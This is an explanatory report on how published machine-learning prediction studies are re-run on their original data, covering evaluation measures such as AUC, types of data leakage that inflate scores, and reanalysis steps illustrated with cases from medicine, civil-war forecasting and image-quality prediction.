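# Re-running published prediction studies on their original data: the flaws found and what replication can correct

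## What a prediction study claims and what it means to re-run one

A prediction study uses records of past cases to build a model that estimates how likely some outcome is in a new case. The outcome might be a civil war in a given country next year, a premature birth or a patient's suicidal thoughts. The model bases its estimate on predictors, such as a country's income, a mother's age or the readings from a brain scan. Most outcomes in this literature are yes-or-no, and a case in which the outcome occurred is called a positive, even if the outcome is harmful.

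Researchers in many fields have traditionally used models for inference, fitting a simple equation to the data and interpreting its coefficients to learn, for instance, whether poor countries have more wars. *From inference to prediction* (2026) traced 255 machine-learning techniques through 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 and found a general move away from inference, including in fields that had long insisted on interpretable models. Prediction studies base their claims on a performance score instead of a coefficient. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, Jessica Hullman describes how a psychologist often fits a function to a small dataset to interpret its parameters, while a machine-learning researcher fits one to a large dataset to say how well it performs on new data.

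In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan use the term "ML-based science" for research that offers a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They found that scientists use such models in three main ways. Some take better prediction as a sign of better understanding, some (mostly in medicine) want better diagnostic tools, and some want to know how predictable something is, such as the course of a person's life. This report is about re-running these studies. An engineer improving a product can work with a rough estimate of a model's performance, but a scientific claim may depend on a small difference between two models. In modelling contests, an impartial third party keeps the test data from the contestants, whereas a scientist usually has the whole dataset while building the model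 and can contaminate the test without noticing.

Claims also differ in breadth. Hullman, replying to a reader, separates the claim that some machine-learning model beats an older method on this dataset from the claim that this type of model beats it on this type of task. A single dataset can settle the first claim but only lend some support to the second, which is usually the one that interests other scientists.

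### Scoring a model on cases it was not trained on

Suppose a researcher trains a model on blood measurements from 100 patients, 10 of whom have some illness, and then counts how many of the same 100 it diagnoses correctly. That count is a very poor measure of how well the model will do on new patients. A lookup table that stores each patient's measurements and diagnosis would score 100% but could not diagnose anyone new. Flexible models can come close to memorizing their data in the same way, which statisticians call overfitting.

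Researchers divide the cases into a training set, from which the model learns, and a separate test set, on which they score it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, explain that a prediction study aims to estimate how accurate predictions would be in the real world, so the analysis should imitate that situation as closely as it can. The test cases represent future patients. If information about them reaches the training stage, the analysis no longer imitates real use, and this is the most common source of the errors known as leakage.

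A single division wastes data when there are few patients. Setting aside 20 of the 100 patients leaves a test set with about two ill people in it, so the score will depend mostly on luck. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher instead splits the patients into five groups of 20, trains a model on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been the test set once. Every patient then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on that patient. The method is called k-fold cross-validation for any number k of groups. Small medical studies often use leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each group is a single patient. With 100 patients, the researcher trains 100 models, each on 99 patients, and tests each model on the patient left out.

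Cross-validation produces many models and one score, so the score describes the procedure for building a model more than it describes any particular model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a test score as support for a claim about expected performance on a given problem, provided the cases were sampled appropriately for that problem. If all 100 patients came from one hospital, a correctly computed score supports a claim about patients like those at that hospital, but a claim about patients elsewhere needs separate evidence. The paper proposes that researchers write down the inference they want to draw, list the assumptions it depends on, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Few prediction studies spell this out, so a second team that re-runs one often has to reconstruct the intended inference before it can say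 whether the score supports it.

### Accuracy, AUC and the baseline

The most natural score is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, but it is badly misleading when one outcome is rare. If 10 of 100 patients are ill, a model that answers "healthy" every time is 90% accurate but finds none of the ill patients. A model that catches 8 of the 10 ill patients and raises 15 false alarms among the 90 healthy ones gets 8 + 75 = 83 cases right. Its accuracy is lower, though doctors would prefer it.

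Rarity isn't the only problem with accuracy. A doctor who fears a missed case more than a false alarm may want to act on a risk of only 5%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 performance measures, classes accuracy as "improper" at nearly all such thresholds. This means that a model whose probabilities are exactly right can score lower than one whose probabilities are wrong.

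Many prediction studies therefore report the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding, but the quantity is simple: pick one positive case and one negative case at random, and the AUC is the chance that the model gives the positive the higher score. A small example can be worked by hand. Say the model gives two positives the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs. The positive at 0.9 beats all three negatives. The positive at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.5. Five pairs out of six are in the right order:

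$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{positives} \times \text{negatives}} = \frac{5}{2 \times 3} \approx 0.83$$

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and coin-flipping has an AUC of about 0.5. The rule that answers "healthy" every time can have high accuracy, but its AUC is also 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score, which makes every pair a tie.

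The AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so halving every score the model gives leaves it unchanged. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk are ill. The AUC is also unreliable when there are few positives. The 900 pairs in the study of 100 patients all involve the same 10 ill people, so a single ill patient who drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.1.

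A high AUC can also hide many false alarms when the condition is rare. If a model screens 10,000 people, 10 of whom are ill, and ranks 100 healthy people above all the ill ones and everyone else below them, its AUC is about 0.99. But to catch the 10 ill people, a clinic would have to call in 110, 100 of them healthy. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, warns about this problem and gives an example with a near-perfect AUC but an average precision of 0.32 (average precision takes into account how many of the flagged cases are real).

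Even a suitable measure is hard to interpret on its own. An AUC of 0.83 is impressive if nobody could predict the illness before, but disappointing if the patient's age alone gives 0.85. A new model therefore has to beat a baseline, which is a simple or older method, on the same cases. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

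Logistic regression gives each predictor one weight, so raising a predictor can only push the probability in one direction. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can pick up a risk that peaks in the middle of a predictor's range. Researchers therefore expect complex models to predict better, and for a long time they believed that such models far outperformed logistic regression, the established method, at predicting civil war. But the comparison is unfair if the researchers tune one model more carefully than the other. Hullman points out that they have every incentive to keep adjusting their own model and little incentive to do the same for the baseline, which they would rather see do badly. A re-run that checks only the new model can miss this unequal tuning.

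### Three acts and their muddled names

A second team that doubts a published score can check it in three ways. It can run the original code on the original data to see whether it gets the same numbers, which tests computational reproducibility. It can do a reanalysis, using modified or new code on the same data to find out whether the claim holds. Or it can test the model or the method on new data, meaning cases the first study never used. These checks answer different questions, and the literature uses inconsistent names for them.

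Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 paper from the group of the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild every figure of a finished article with a single command. Epidemiologists later used "reproduce" in this sense and "replicate" for a new study with new data, while many political scientists used "replication" for both. In 2009 a machine learning workshop paper swapped the two meanings, with little justification, and other authors followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, adopted swapped definitions for its badges in 2016. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the ACM has since exchanged the two definitions to match everyone else's. Papers from the years in between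 still use the old meanings, so a reader has to check what was done rather than rely on the label.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and "replicability" as getting consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. Neither definition covers reanalysis with different methods. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes checks on published research, uses "robustness" for asking the same question of the same data with another justifiable analysis. The Center acknowledges that it added to the confusion over terms, since some of its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new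 data.

Results from the Center for Open Science's SCORE program show why the different kinds of check need separate names. The Center's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes SCORE's checks of social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, so most could not be re-run. Teams could test 143 papers, and they reproduced the results at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. At least five independent analysts also reanalysed each of 100 papers in their own way, and 74% of those analyses led to the original conclusion. In tests with new data, the findings of 49% of 164 papers held up. The samples differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly, and they are weak evidence about prediction models because SCORE was not a study of them. The finding that does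 apply to prediction studies is that success on one kind of check was only weakly related to success on another.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "reproducible" in yet another way. They call a finding reproducible if its code and data are available and the data analysis is correct. On their Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they reject the narrower, computational sense because a paper with an outright bug in its code would still count as reproducible. For example, a program that mistakenly copies test patients into the training set will print the same inflated AUC on any computer.

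The wider definition requires somebody to decide what "correct" means. In the preprint, the two rely on consensus among machine-learning researchers, as found in textbooks for example, and give their own arguments where there is no consensus. Some errors are easy to judge, since hardly anyone defends training a model on its own test cases. Researchers can reasonably disagree about other choices, and a reanalysis that depends on one of those is weaker evidence of an error. The definition also covers two different failings. A paper can fail to meet it because its authors never released their code or because its open code contains a serious mistake, and only the second gives any reason to think the score was wrong.

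A wrong score does not make the claim false. If an AUC of 0.95 drops to 0.60 after someone corrects the evaluation, the blood test may still carry a signal that a larger study would find, but the paper's evidence for a strong signal is gone. More generally, according to Princeton University's page, a failure means that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances than its authors asserted. The page does not present failures as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan reports several in his own applied work and expects to have more.

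## The flaws that raise a model's score

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious link between the predictors and the outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The link doesn't exist in the setting the claim is about, so a model that relies on it scores well in the study and worse elsewhere. They sorted the errors that reviewers had found in 17 fields into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test cases, one from predictors the model shouldn't have had, and three from test cases that differ from those the claim is about. Other flaws, such as picking the best of many models on the test set, can raise a score without any such link.

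### Test cases that reach the training stage

The simplest flaw is having no test set. The lookup table of patients is the extreme example, but some standard methods do much the same. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, mention the one-nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the outcome of the most similar training case. If a researcher scores this method on its own training cases, each case's closest match is itself, so the method looks perfect.

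Another flaw is preprocessing all the data together, before splitting it into training and test sets. Researchers usually fill in missing values and put the predictors on a common scale before training a model. If one outcome is rare, they may also over-sample it by adding copies or synthetic versions of the rare cases. Over-sampling before the split greatly inflates the score. Suppose a study has 10 ill patients and 90 healthy ones, and the researcher copies each ill patient's record until it appears nine times, giving 90 records of each kind. In five-fold cross-validation, the chance that all nine records of a given patient fall into the same group is about 1 in 390,000. Virtually every ill patient in a test group is therefore also in the training set, so the model can score well by memorizing their records. Re-runs of studies that predict premature birth from electrical recordings found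 this error. Synthetic cases cause a weaker leak. Software usually makes them by blending two real cases, so a training case may be partly derived from a test patient. Splitting first and over-sampling only the training groups prevents both problems.

Scaling leaks far less information. To scale a blood measurement, a researcher subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. If the average covers all 100 patients, the 20 test patients shift it slightly, which gives the model almost no information about who is ill. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, introduced this kind of error into 2,047 datasets and found that it inflated the AUC by at most 0.005. Filling in missing values is riskier because some methods use the outcome. With these methods, a gap in an ill test patient's record gets a value typical of ill people, which the model can use to predict the diagnosis.

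### Selecting predictors on all the data

Genetic studies often have thousands of predictors and fewer than a hundred cases, so researchers keep only the predictors most closely related to the outcome and train the model on those. If they make this selection with all the cases and cross-validate afterwards, the score is too high because the test cases were used to choose the predictors, even though no model trains on its own test cases.

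The effect is strong enough to find signal in pure noise. Take 50 people, 25 of them ill, and 5,000 predictors that are just random numbers. The true correlation between each predictor and the illness is zero, but in a sample of $n$ people the measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{49}} \approx 0.14$$

By luck, about 114 of the 5,000 predictors (2.3%) will have a correlation more than two standard deviations above zero, which here means roughly 0.29 or more. A researcher who keeps the best 100 gets 100 useless predictors that each look mildly informative about these 50 people, including those later used as test cases.

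Many weak predictors can combine into a strong one. A correlation of 0.29 means that ill people average about 0.6 standard deviations higher on that predictor than healthy people. If the researcher adds 100 such predictors, the gap between the groups grows 100-fold, but the random spread within each group grows only about 10-fold because independent errors partly cancel. The groups end up about six standard deviations apart, and almost any method can separate them.

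Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated this design in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They kept the 100 predictors most correlated with the outcome, applied the one-nearest-neighbour method and got an average cross-validation error of 3% over 50 simulations, although the true error rate of any method on such data is 50%. In a random group of 10 people, the chosen predictors still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the outcome. When they repeated the selection in every round of cross-validation, using only the training groups, the correlations in the held-out group averaged about zero. Five-fold cross-validation then involves five separate selections, which may well produce five different lists of predictors.

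The same thing happens with real measurements. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) used two well-known datasets on which earlier researchers had reported very low error rates from a handful of genes. One held the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples (40 tumors and 22 normal), and the other held the activity of 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukemia. When they selected genes using all the samples, three genes were enough for a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukemia data. When they put the selection inside the cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%. The genes carried a real signal, but selecting them using all the samples had overstated it.

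They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could have any real connection to the label. With 128 genes selected using all the samples, the leave-one-out error was still close to zero, and with only eight genes it was about 10%. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% error expected from randomly calling samples tumors in the true proportion, 40 out of 62.

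*The Elements of Statistical Learning* allows one exception to the rule that selection belongs inside the cross-validation. Researchers may screen the predictors beforehand if the screening ignores the outcome, for instance by keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary the most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is safe. Because experts still disagree, a reanalysis shouldn't give this kind of screening the same weight as selection that used the outcome.

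### Duplicates and predictors that give the answer away

Duplicate records have the same effect as over-sampling before the split. If two hospitals pool their data, a patient who attended both may end up in both the training set and the test set. The better a model can memorize individual cases, the more it gains from this. In Roth's experiments, random forests gained more from duplicates than logistic regression did, so contaminated data can make a complex model appear to beat a simple one.

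An illegitimate predictor is one that the model would not have when it makes the prediction, or one that already contains the outcome. A dispute over predicting high blood pressure shows how hard these can be to judge. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used health records covering almost 95% of the population of Maine to predict who would first be diagnosed with high blood pressure in the following year. The model was built on 823,627 patients with records from 2013 and tested on 680,810 patients with records from 2014. The AUC was 0.917 for the first group and 0.870 for the second. The study sensibly excluded everyone who already had a diagnosis, but it left prescriptions among the more than 15,000 candidate predictors.

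Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, found in the study's appendix that five of the six most important predictors were common drugs for high blood pressure, such as lisinopril and amlodipine. A patient who takes lisinopril has probably already seen a doctor about high blood pressure, even if nobody recorded the diagnosis. The model may therefore have been identifying people whose diagnosis was missing from their records, instead of predicting new illness as intended.

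The comment does not include a re-run on the Maine data, so it doesn't show how far the 0.870 would fall. To show the effect of such a predictor, Chiavegatto Filho and his co-authors predicted which Covid-19 patients would enter intensive care. The AUC was 0.76 with mechanical ventilation among the predictors and 0.64 without it. Precision, the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. Ventilation usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, so it can't help predict the admission.

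Part of the drugs' predictive value could be real, because doctors also prescribe several of them for heart disease, and heart patients may have a higher risk of high blood pressure. Ye and colleagues report that older models based on ordinary risk factors had reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.81, so a corrected model might still perform reasonably well. But the claim to have improved on those models depends on the part of the score that is in doubt. The journal invited the corresponding author to reply and got no answer.

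Testing on the 2014 records did not expose the problem, because they contain the same kind of prescriptions as the 2013 records. Whether the drugs are legitimate predictors also depends on what the study claims the model can do. A hospital could reasonably use prescriptions to find patients with unrecorded high blood pressure.

### Test cases unlike the ones in the claim

The remaining three types can occur even if the researcher splits the data first. One is training on data from later than the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that if a study claims to forecast an outcome, its test set should contain nothing from before the training period. A random split of yearly data on civil wars would let a model train on a country's record for 1995 and then be tested on 1990. Wars last for years and make countries poorer, so the later record contains traces of the earlier war. Ordinary cross-validation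 mixes the years in the same way. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, cite work on the automated management of computer systems in which a random split gave misleadingly better results than training only on earlier data.

Another flaw is dependence between training and test cases, most often because both sets contain the same people. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study, criticized by Oner and colleagues, that predicted gene mutations from images of tissue. Its claim was about new patients, but images of the same patients were in both the training and test sets. Related people can cause the same problem. Sasse and colleagues describe a brain-scan dataset that includes twins and siblings, whose scans resemble each other more than strangers' scans do. If one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test case nearly duplicates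 a training case.

Repeated measurements also make a study look larger than it is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, consider 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. If each person supplied 20 segments, leave-one-out cross-validation on the segments would test the model on one segment after training it on the other 19 from the same person. Repeating a random split many times doesn't help, because it gives a stable estimate of accuracy on new segments from people already in the training data. The researcher has to hold back all of a person's segments together. Software doesn't report an error when segments from one person end up in both training and test data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists the usual signs as unusually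 high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between categories, which a researcher could mistake for success.

Dependence between training and test data is harmless if the claim allows for it. For example, a device that will monitor 30 people next month can be trained on recordings of the same people from this month. For a claim about anyone else, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the split between training and test data has to account for the dependence, which is hard when its full structure is unknown.

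The last of the eight types is a test set that doesn't represent the population in the claim. Zech and colleagues found that models trained to spot pneumonia on images from one hospital did not generalize to another, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. Bone and colleagues criticized an autism study for leaving out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Ambroise and McLachlan saw the same effect in the colon data. When they deleted tissue samples with doubtful labels, the selection bias almost vanished, but they warned that this was not reassuring, since a rule will always do well once the difficult cases are removed.

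Apicella and colleagues object to calling this leakage because no information passes from the test cases to the training stage. They consider it a biased evaluation that needs a separate name. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, as with the other types, a spurious correlation between predictors and outcome makes the score too high. The disagreement matters mainly for counting papers with leakage, because the total depends on the definition.

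### Inflated results without leakage

Researchers usually try several methods with several settings, and many report whichever did best on the test set. Apicella and colleagues also class this as evaluation bias, while Roth calls it "selection leakage". It's easy to calculate how much this can add to a model's score.

Suppose a researcher trains 20 models that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.70, and scores them on 100 test cases. Each measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.046. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected accuracy of the winner is therefore

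$$0.70 + 1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.046 \approx 0.79$$

On new cases the winner would get 0.70 like all the others.

This assumes that the models' errors are independent, which overstates the effect. All 20 models are tested on the same 100 patients, and most of them will misjudge a patient with odd symptoms. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-0.5} \approx 0.71$ and the top model scores about 0.76. A larger test set reduces the excess much more. With 10,000 test cases and independent errors, the top model's expected score is only 0.71. In Roth's experiments, too, picking the best-scoring of several random starting points for a model raised the AUC in small datasets, but the effect had disappeared by 5,000 cases.

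Choosing by score is a reasonable way to find a good model, since some of the 20 are better than others, but it is a mistake to report the score that decided the choice. Sasse and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation, which separates choosing from scoring. The researcher splits the 100 patients into five groups and tests on each group in turn. For each test group, the researcher runs a second cross-validation within the other 80 patients to choose among the 20 models, then trains the chosen model on all 80 and scores it once on the 20 patients held back. This works only if the researcher accepts the result, because changing the list of models after a disappointing score and running everything again means choosing on the test set. Sasse and colleagues mention a machine learning competition in which repeated scoring on the test set led to a team's disqualification and the withdrawal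 of its paper.

An under-tuned baseline inflates the margin between two models without changing the new model's score. In the example above, a baseline with a true accuracy of 0.70 that is tried once will score about 0.70 on average, and the best of the 20 new models will seem to beat it by nine points, although the baseline and the new models differ only in the number of attempts. The baseline may also perform worse than it could. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that political scientists designed their logistic regressions for civil war to explain past conflicts and never tuned them to predict new ones.

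Besides using accuracy for rare outcomes, a study can mislead by reporting precision on an over-sampled test set. The model discussed earlier catches 8 of 10 ill patients and raises 15 false alarms among 90 healthy ones. Of the 23 people it flags, 8 are ill, so its precision is 35%. If the researcher over-samples the test set until it contains 90 ill and 90 healthy records, the same model catches 72 and still raises 15 false alarms, which gives a precision of 83%. The model hasn't changed, and the higher figure would hold only in a clinic where half the patients were ill. The choice of metric also gives researchers another chance to select a favourable result, since Roth found that it changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets.

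Omitting estimates of uncertainty can make a lucky score look reliable, though it doesn't raise the score itself. Kapoor and Narayanan found that 9 of 12 papers on predicting civil war compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. They looked closely at a model by Blair and Sambanis because its test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUC was 0.85, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant difference between the model and any of the paper's four baselines.

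Published confidence intervals aren't always reliable. Researchers who use cross-validation often calculate an interval from the spread of the scores across the groups, as if those scores were independent. They aren't, because the models are trained on many of the same patients. In five-fold cross-validation on 100 patients, any two models share 60 of their 80 training patients. Roth found that intervals calculated in the usual way, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 55% of the time.

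### Where each flaw becomes visible

A careful reader can usually tell from the article itself if a study had no test set, used accuracy as the only score for a rare outcome, gave no confidence interval or had 11 positives in its test set. The article may also show that a study claiming to forecast used a random split. Articles tend to be too brief to reveal most other flaws. Baygin and colleagues consider it insufficient to state that a study used ten-fold cross-validation, because this leaves out whether each patient's records stayed in the same fold and which steps came before the split. Apicella and colleagues cite a review of 32 papers on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, several of which gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell whether leakage had occurred.

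The order of the steps is usually clear only from the code. "We selected the 50 most relevant genes and evaluated the model by cross-validation" could mean that the genes were selected using all the data, which is wrong, or using only the training data in each fold, which is right. The code also shows whether the test cases were used to fill in missing values and how much the baseline was tuned. Finding duplicates requires the data as well. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that their count of affected papers is too low because most of the reviews they drew on had examined only the articles. Even complete code may not reveal that the published model was the best of many, because a researcher who tried 20 models can delete the other 19 before publishing.

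Illegitimate predictors are different because someone can have the article, the code and the data and still miss them. A programmer who has never heard of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, would see only a column of ones and zeros. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify such a predictor, and that researchers need an account of how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. A predictor that ranks far above the others is a reason to ask a doctor, but some legitimate predictors are very strong. Researchers also need knowledge of the field to see that two proteins belong to the same family, or that patients at one hospital differ from patients elsewhere. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark that measures the effect of leakage on six datasets, leaves out stand-ins for the outcome, measurements taken after it, training on future data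 and repeated records of the same person.

Automatic checks for leakage can also flag code that is legitimate for its task. Apicella and colleagues criticize a scan of 100,000 publicly available programs, which detected leakage in about 30% of them, because it looked for suspicious patterns in the code without considering what each program was for. In some tasks the model only has to make predictions for a fixed set of cases that the researcher already has, such as the unlabelled half of a finished archive. Preprocessing can then legitimately use the predictors of those cases, though not their outcomes. The same code would be an error in a study that claimed its model worked on new patients.

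## How a reanalysis is carried out

### From the claim to the published number

A reanalyst first chooses the claim to test and the number that supports it. An article may report dozens of scores, and the relevant number is often the difference between two of them. The civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, so the number to check was the gap between two AUCs. A flaw that raised both AUCs by 0.05 would not affect that claim, but one that raised only the complex model's AUC could explain the whole gap. Writing the number down in advance also stops the reanalyst from switching to a weaker score in the same article if the main one holds up.

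The next step is to get the data and code, and many attempts end there. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in their search and kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, used a separate test set and came with complete code and data. Researchers who share everything may be more careful than those who don't, so an error rate among their papers doesn't necessarily apply to other papers.

The reanalyst then runs the original code on the original data without changing either. Suppose an article reports an AUC of 0.95 and a corrected version of the analysis gives 0.80. If the reanalyst never reproduced the 0.95, the drop could come from the correction, but it could also come from newer software, a different random split or a data file updated since publication. Reproducing the 0.95 first rules out those other explanations. Failing to reproduce it is also a finding, but it reveals little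 about the cause. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow that helps scientists who don't program to re-implement published models, recommends comparing the new scripts with the published code line by line at this point, because a changed learning rate or number of training rounds can alter the result even on identical data.

### Tracing the steps and repairing the flaws

After reproducing the published result, the reanalyst (or an AI agent doing the same job) follows the code from the raw data to the final score, mainly to find where the program splits the data and which steps come before the split. The reanalyst also looks for patients who appear on both sides of the split, identical or nearly identical rows, and predictors recorded after the outcome.

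Reanalysts can use Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheet" as a checklist. It was designed for researchers to fill in about their own models, and its 21 questions cover the eight types of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers with errors, though by then they knew what the errors were. They also note that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

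Software can do part of the searching. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, describes an R package that looks for near-identical rows and tests how well each predictor separates the outcomes by itself. In Korkmaz's example, it flags any predictor that scores 0.90 or more. This scan would catch a column that copies the diagnosis but could easily miss a drug. If 10% of the people with the illness take the drug and nobody else does, the drug reveals the diagnosis for that 10%, but its AUC is only 0.55 because the other 90% have the same value for this predictor as the healthy people.

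The reanalyst repairs one flaw, re-runs everything and records the score before repairing the next. Korkmaz adds that the two runs should use the same folds, since otherwise the change in score may come from the new split. In one of Korkmaz's examples, 40 simulated people have three measurements each and the predictors are random numbers. A model trained on them has an AUC of 0.54. Adding a predictor calculated from the outcome raises the AUC to 0.92, and because the folds are the same, the new predictor must have caused the increase. Sometimes the repair is itself a new split, for instance to keep each patient's records together. The best option then is to compare many random splits of the old kind with many of the new kind.

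### Shuffled labels, fair baselines and uncertainty

A run on shuffled labels can expose flaws that are easy to overlook in code. The reanalyst reassigns the outcomes among the patients at random, as Ambroise and McLachlan did with the colon samples, and runs the whole analysis again. The AUC should drop to about 0.5. *PRAISE* recommends this check whenever a score is higher than expected. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 60 cases and random labels, a model got 93.3% right when they selected predictors on all the data, but only 51.7% when they selected them inside the cross-validation.

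A single shuffle can mislead. With 10 ill patients among 100, the AUC of a purely random ranking varies with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{10+90+1}{12 \times 10 \times 90}} \approx 0.10$$

so one shuffled run with an AUC of 0.6 is unremarkable, while an average of 0.6 over 200 shuffles would be a clear sign of trouble.

The shuffle also has to come before every step that uses the outcome. If the authors' data file contains only the 100 genes they had already selected, shuffling the labels in that file will bring the AUC down to 0.5 and hide the selection error. The test also misses illegitimate predictors, such as a blood pressure drug used to predict high blood pressure. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks the link between the drug and the condition, so the AUC falls to 0.5, as it would for a valid model. A large gap between the real score and the shuffled scores doesn't show that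 a study is sound, because a leak can cause the gap just as real signal can. Korkmaz calls the comparison "diagnostic rather than dispositive".

Next, the reanalyst tunes and tests the baseline with the same folds, preprocessing and number of settings as the new model. This can take a lot of computing. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings requires 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 rounds of training per model. If the baseline then performs as well as the new model, the claim that the new model is better fails.

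The reanalyst should also give an uncertainty interval for the corrected score and for any published score that lacks one. In a test set with only three positives, an example from Baygin and colleagues, one more missed case lowers the sensitivity (the share of positives the model catches) by 33 percentage points. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated their interval for Blair and Sambanis's civil war model by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one, with repetition, scoring the model on each and measuring how widely the scores vary. To compare two models, the reanalyst should score both on each redrawn test set and look at the spread of the difference, because both are tested on the same cases.

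Before publishing, the reanalyst shows the original authors the result. Kapoor and Narayanan sent drafts to the researchers whose work they criticized, and thanked four of them for quick and helpful replies. The original authors may spot a mistake in the reanalysis, and may know details of their own procedure that the article leaves out.

### When the code is missing

If the original code is unavailable, a reanalyst can write two new versions of the model from the article's description, one that evaluates it correctly and one that contains the suspected flaw. If only the flawed version returns the published score, the flaw is probably the explanation. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), a team at Ghent University used this method on eleven studies of premature birth. The flawed versions over-sampled the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

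In *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features*, Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe (2022) reanalysed five papers on predicting how people will rate the quality of an image or video. Studies in this field usually score predictions by the rank correlation between the predicted ratings and the average ratings from human viewers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All five papers reported results well above the best in the field, which normally advances in small steps.

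The models work in stages. The researcher takes a neural network that already recognizes objects and continues training it on quality ratings, which is called fine-tuning. The network's internal values then become the predictors for a second model, which predicts the rating. Each stage needs the same separation of training and test cases, and it's easy to get one of them wrong. Götz-Hahn and colleagues identified four leaks:

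- In DeepBIQ, an image model, the fine-tuning used every image, including those that later served as test cases.
- In two video models, CNN-SVR and CNN-LSTM, frames from the same video were in both the training set and the validation set (the cases that show when to stop training). Fine-tuning therefore continued after the network had begun to memorize the videos.
- In the same two models, most of the test videos for the second stage had already been through fine-tuning.
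- MultiGAP-NRIQA, another image model, was tested on a dataset with 81 original pictures and 125 degraded versions of each. A random split put versions of the same picture on both sides.

They rebuilt each model with and without the leaks. The rank correlations were:

| Model | Dataset | Published | Rebuilt with leaks | Rebuilt without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBIQ | LIVE-in-the-wild (photographs) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
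| DeepBIQ | TID2013 (degraded images) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| CNN-SVR | KoNViD-1k (videos) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| CNN-LSTM | KoNViD-1k (videos) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| MultiGAP-NRIQA | KADID-10k (degraded images) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The corrected models were worse than methods that already existed. On the videos, an older method had reached 0.78.

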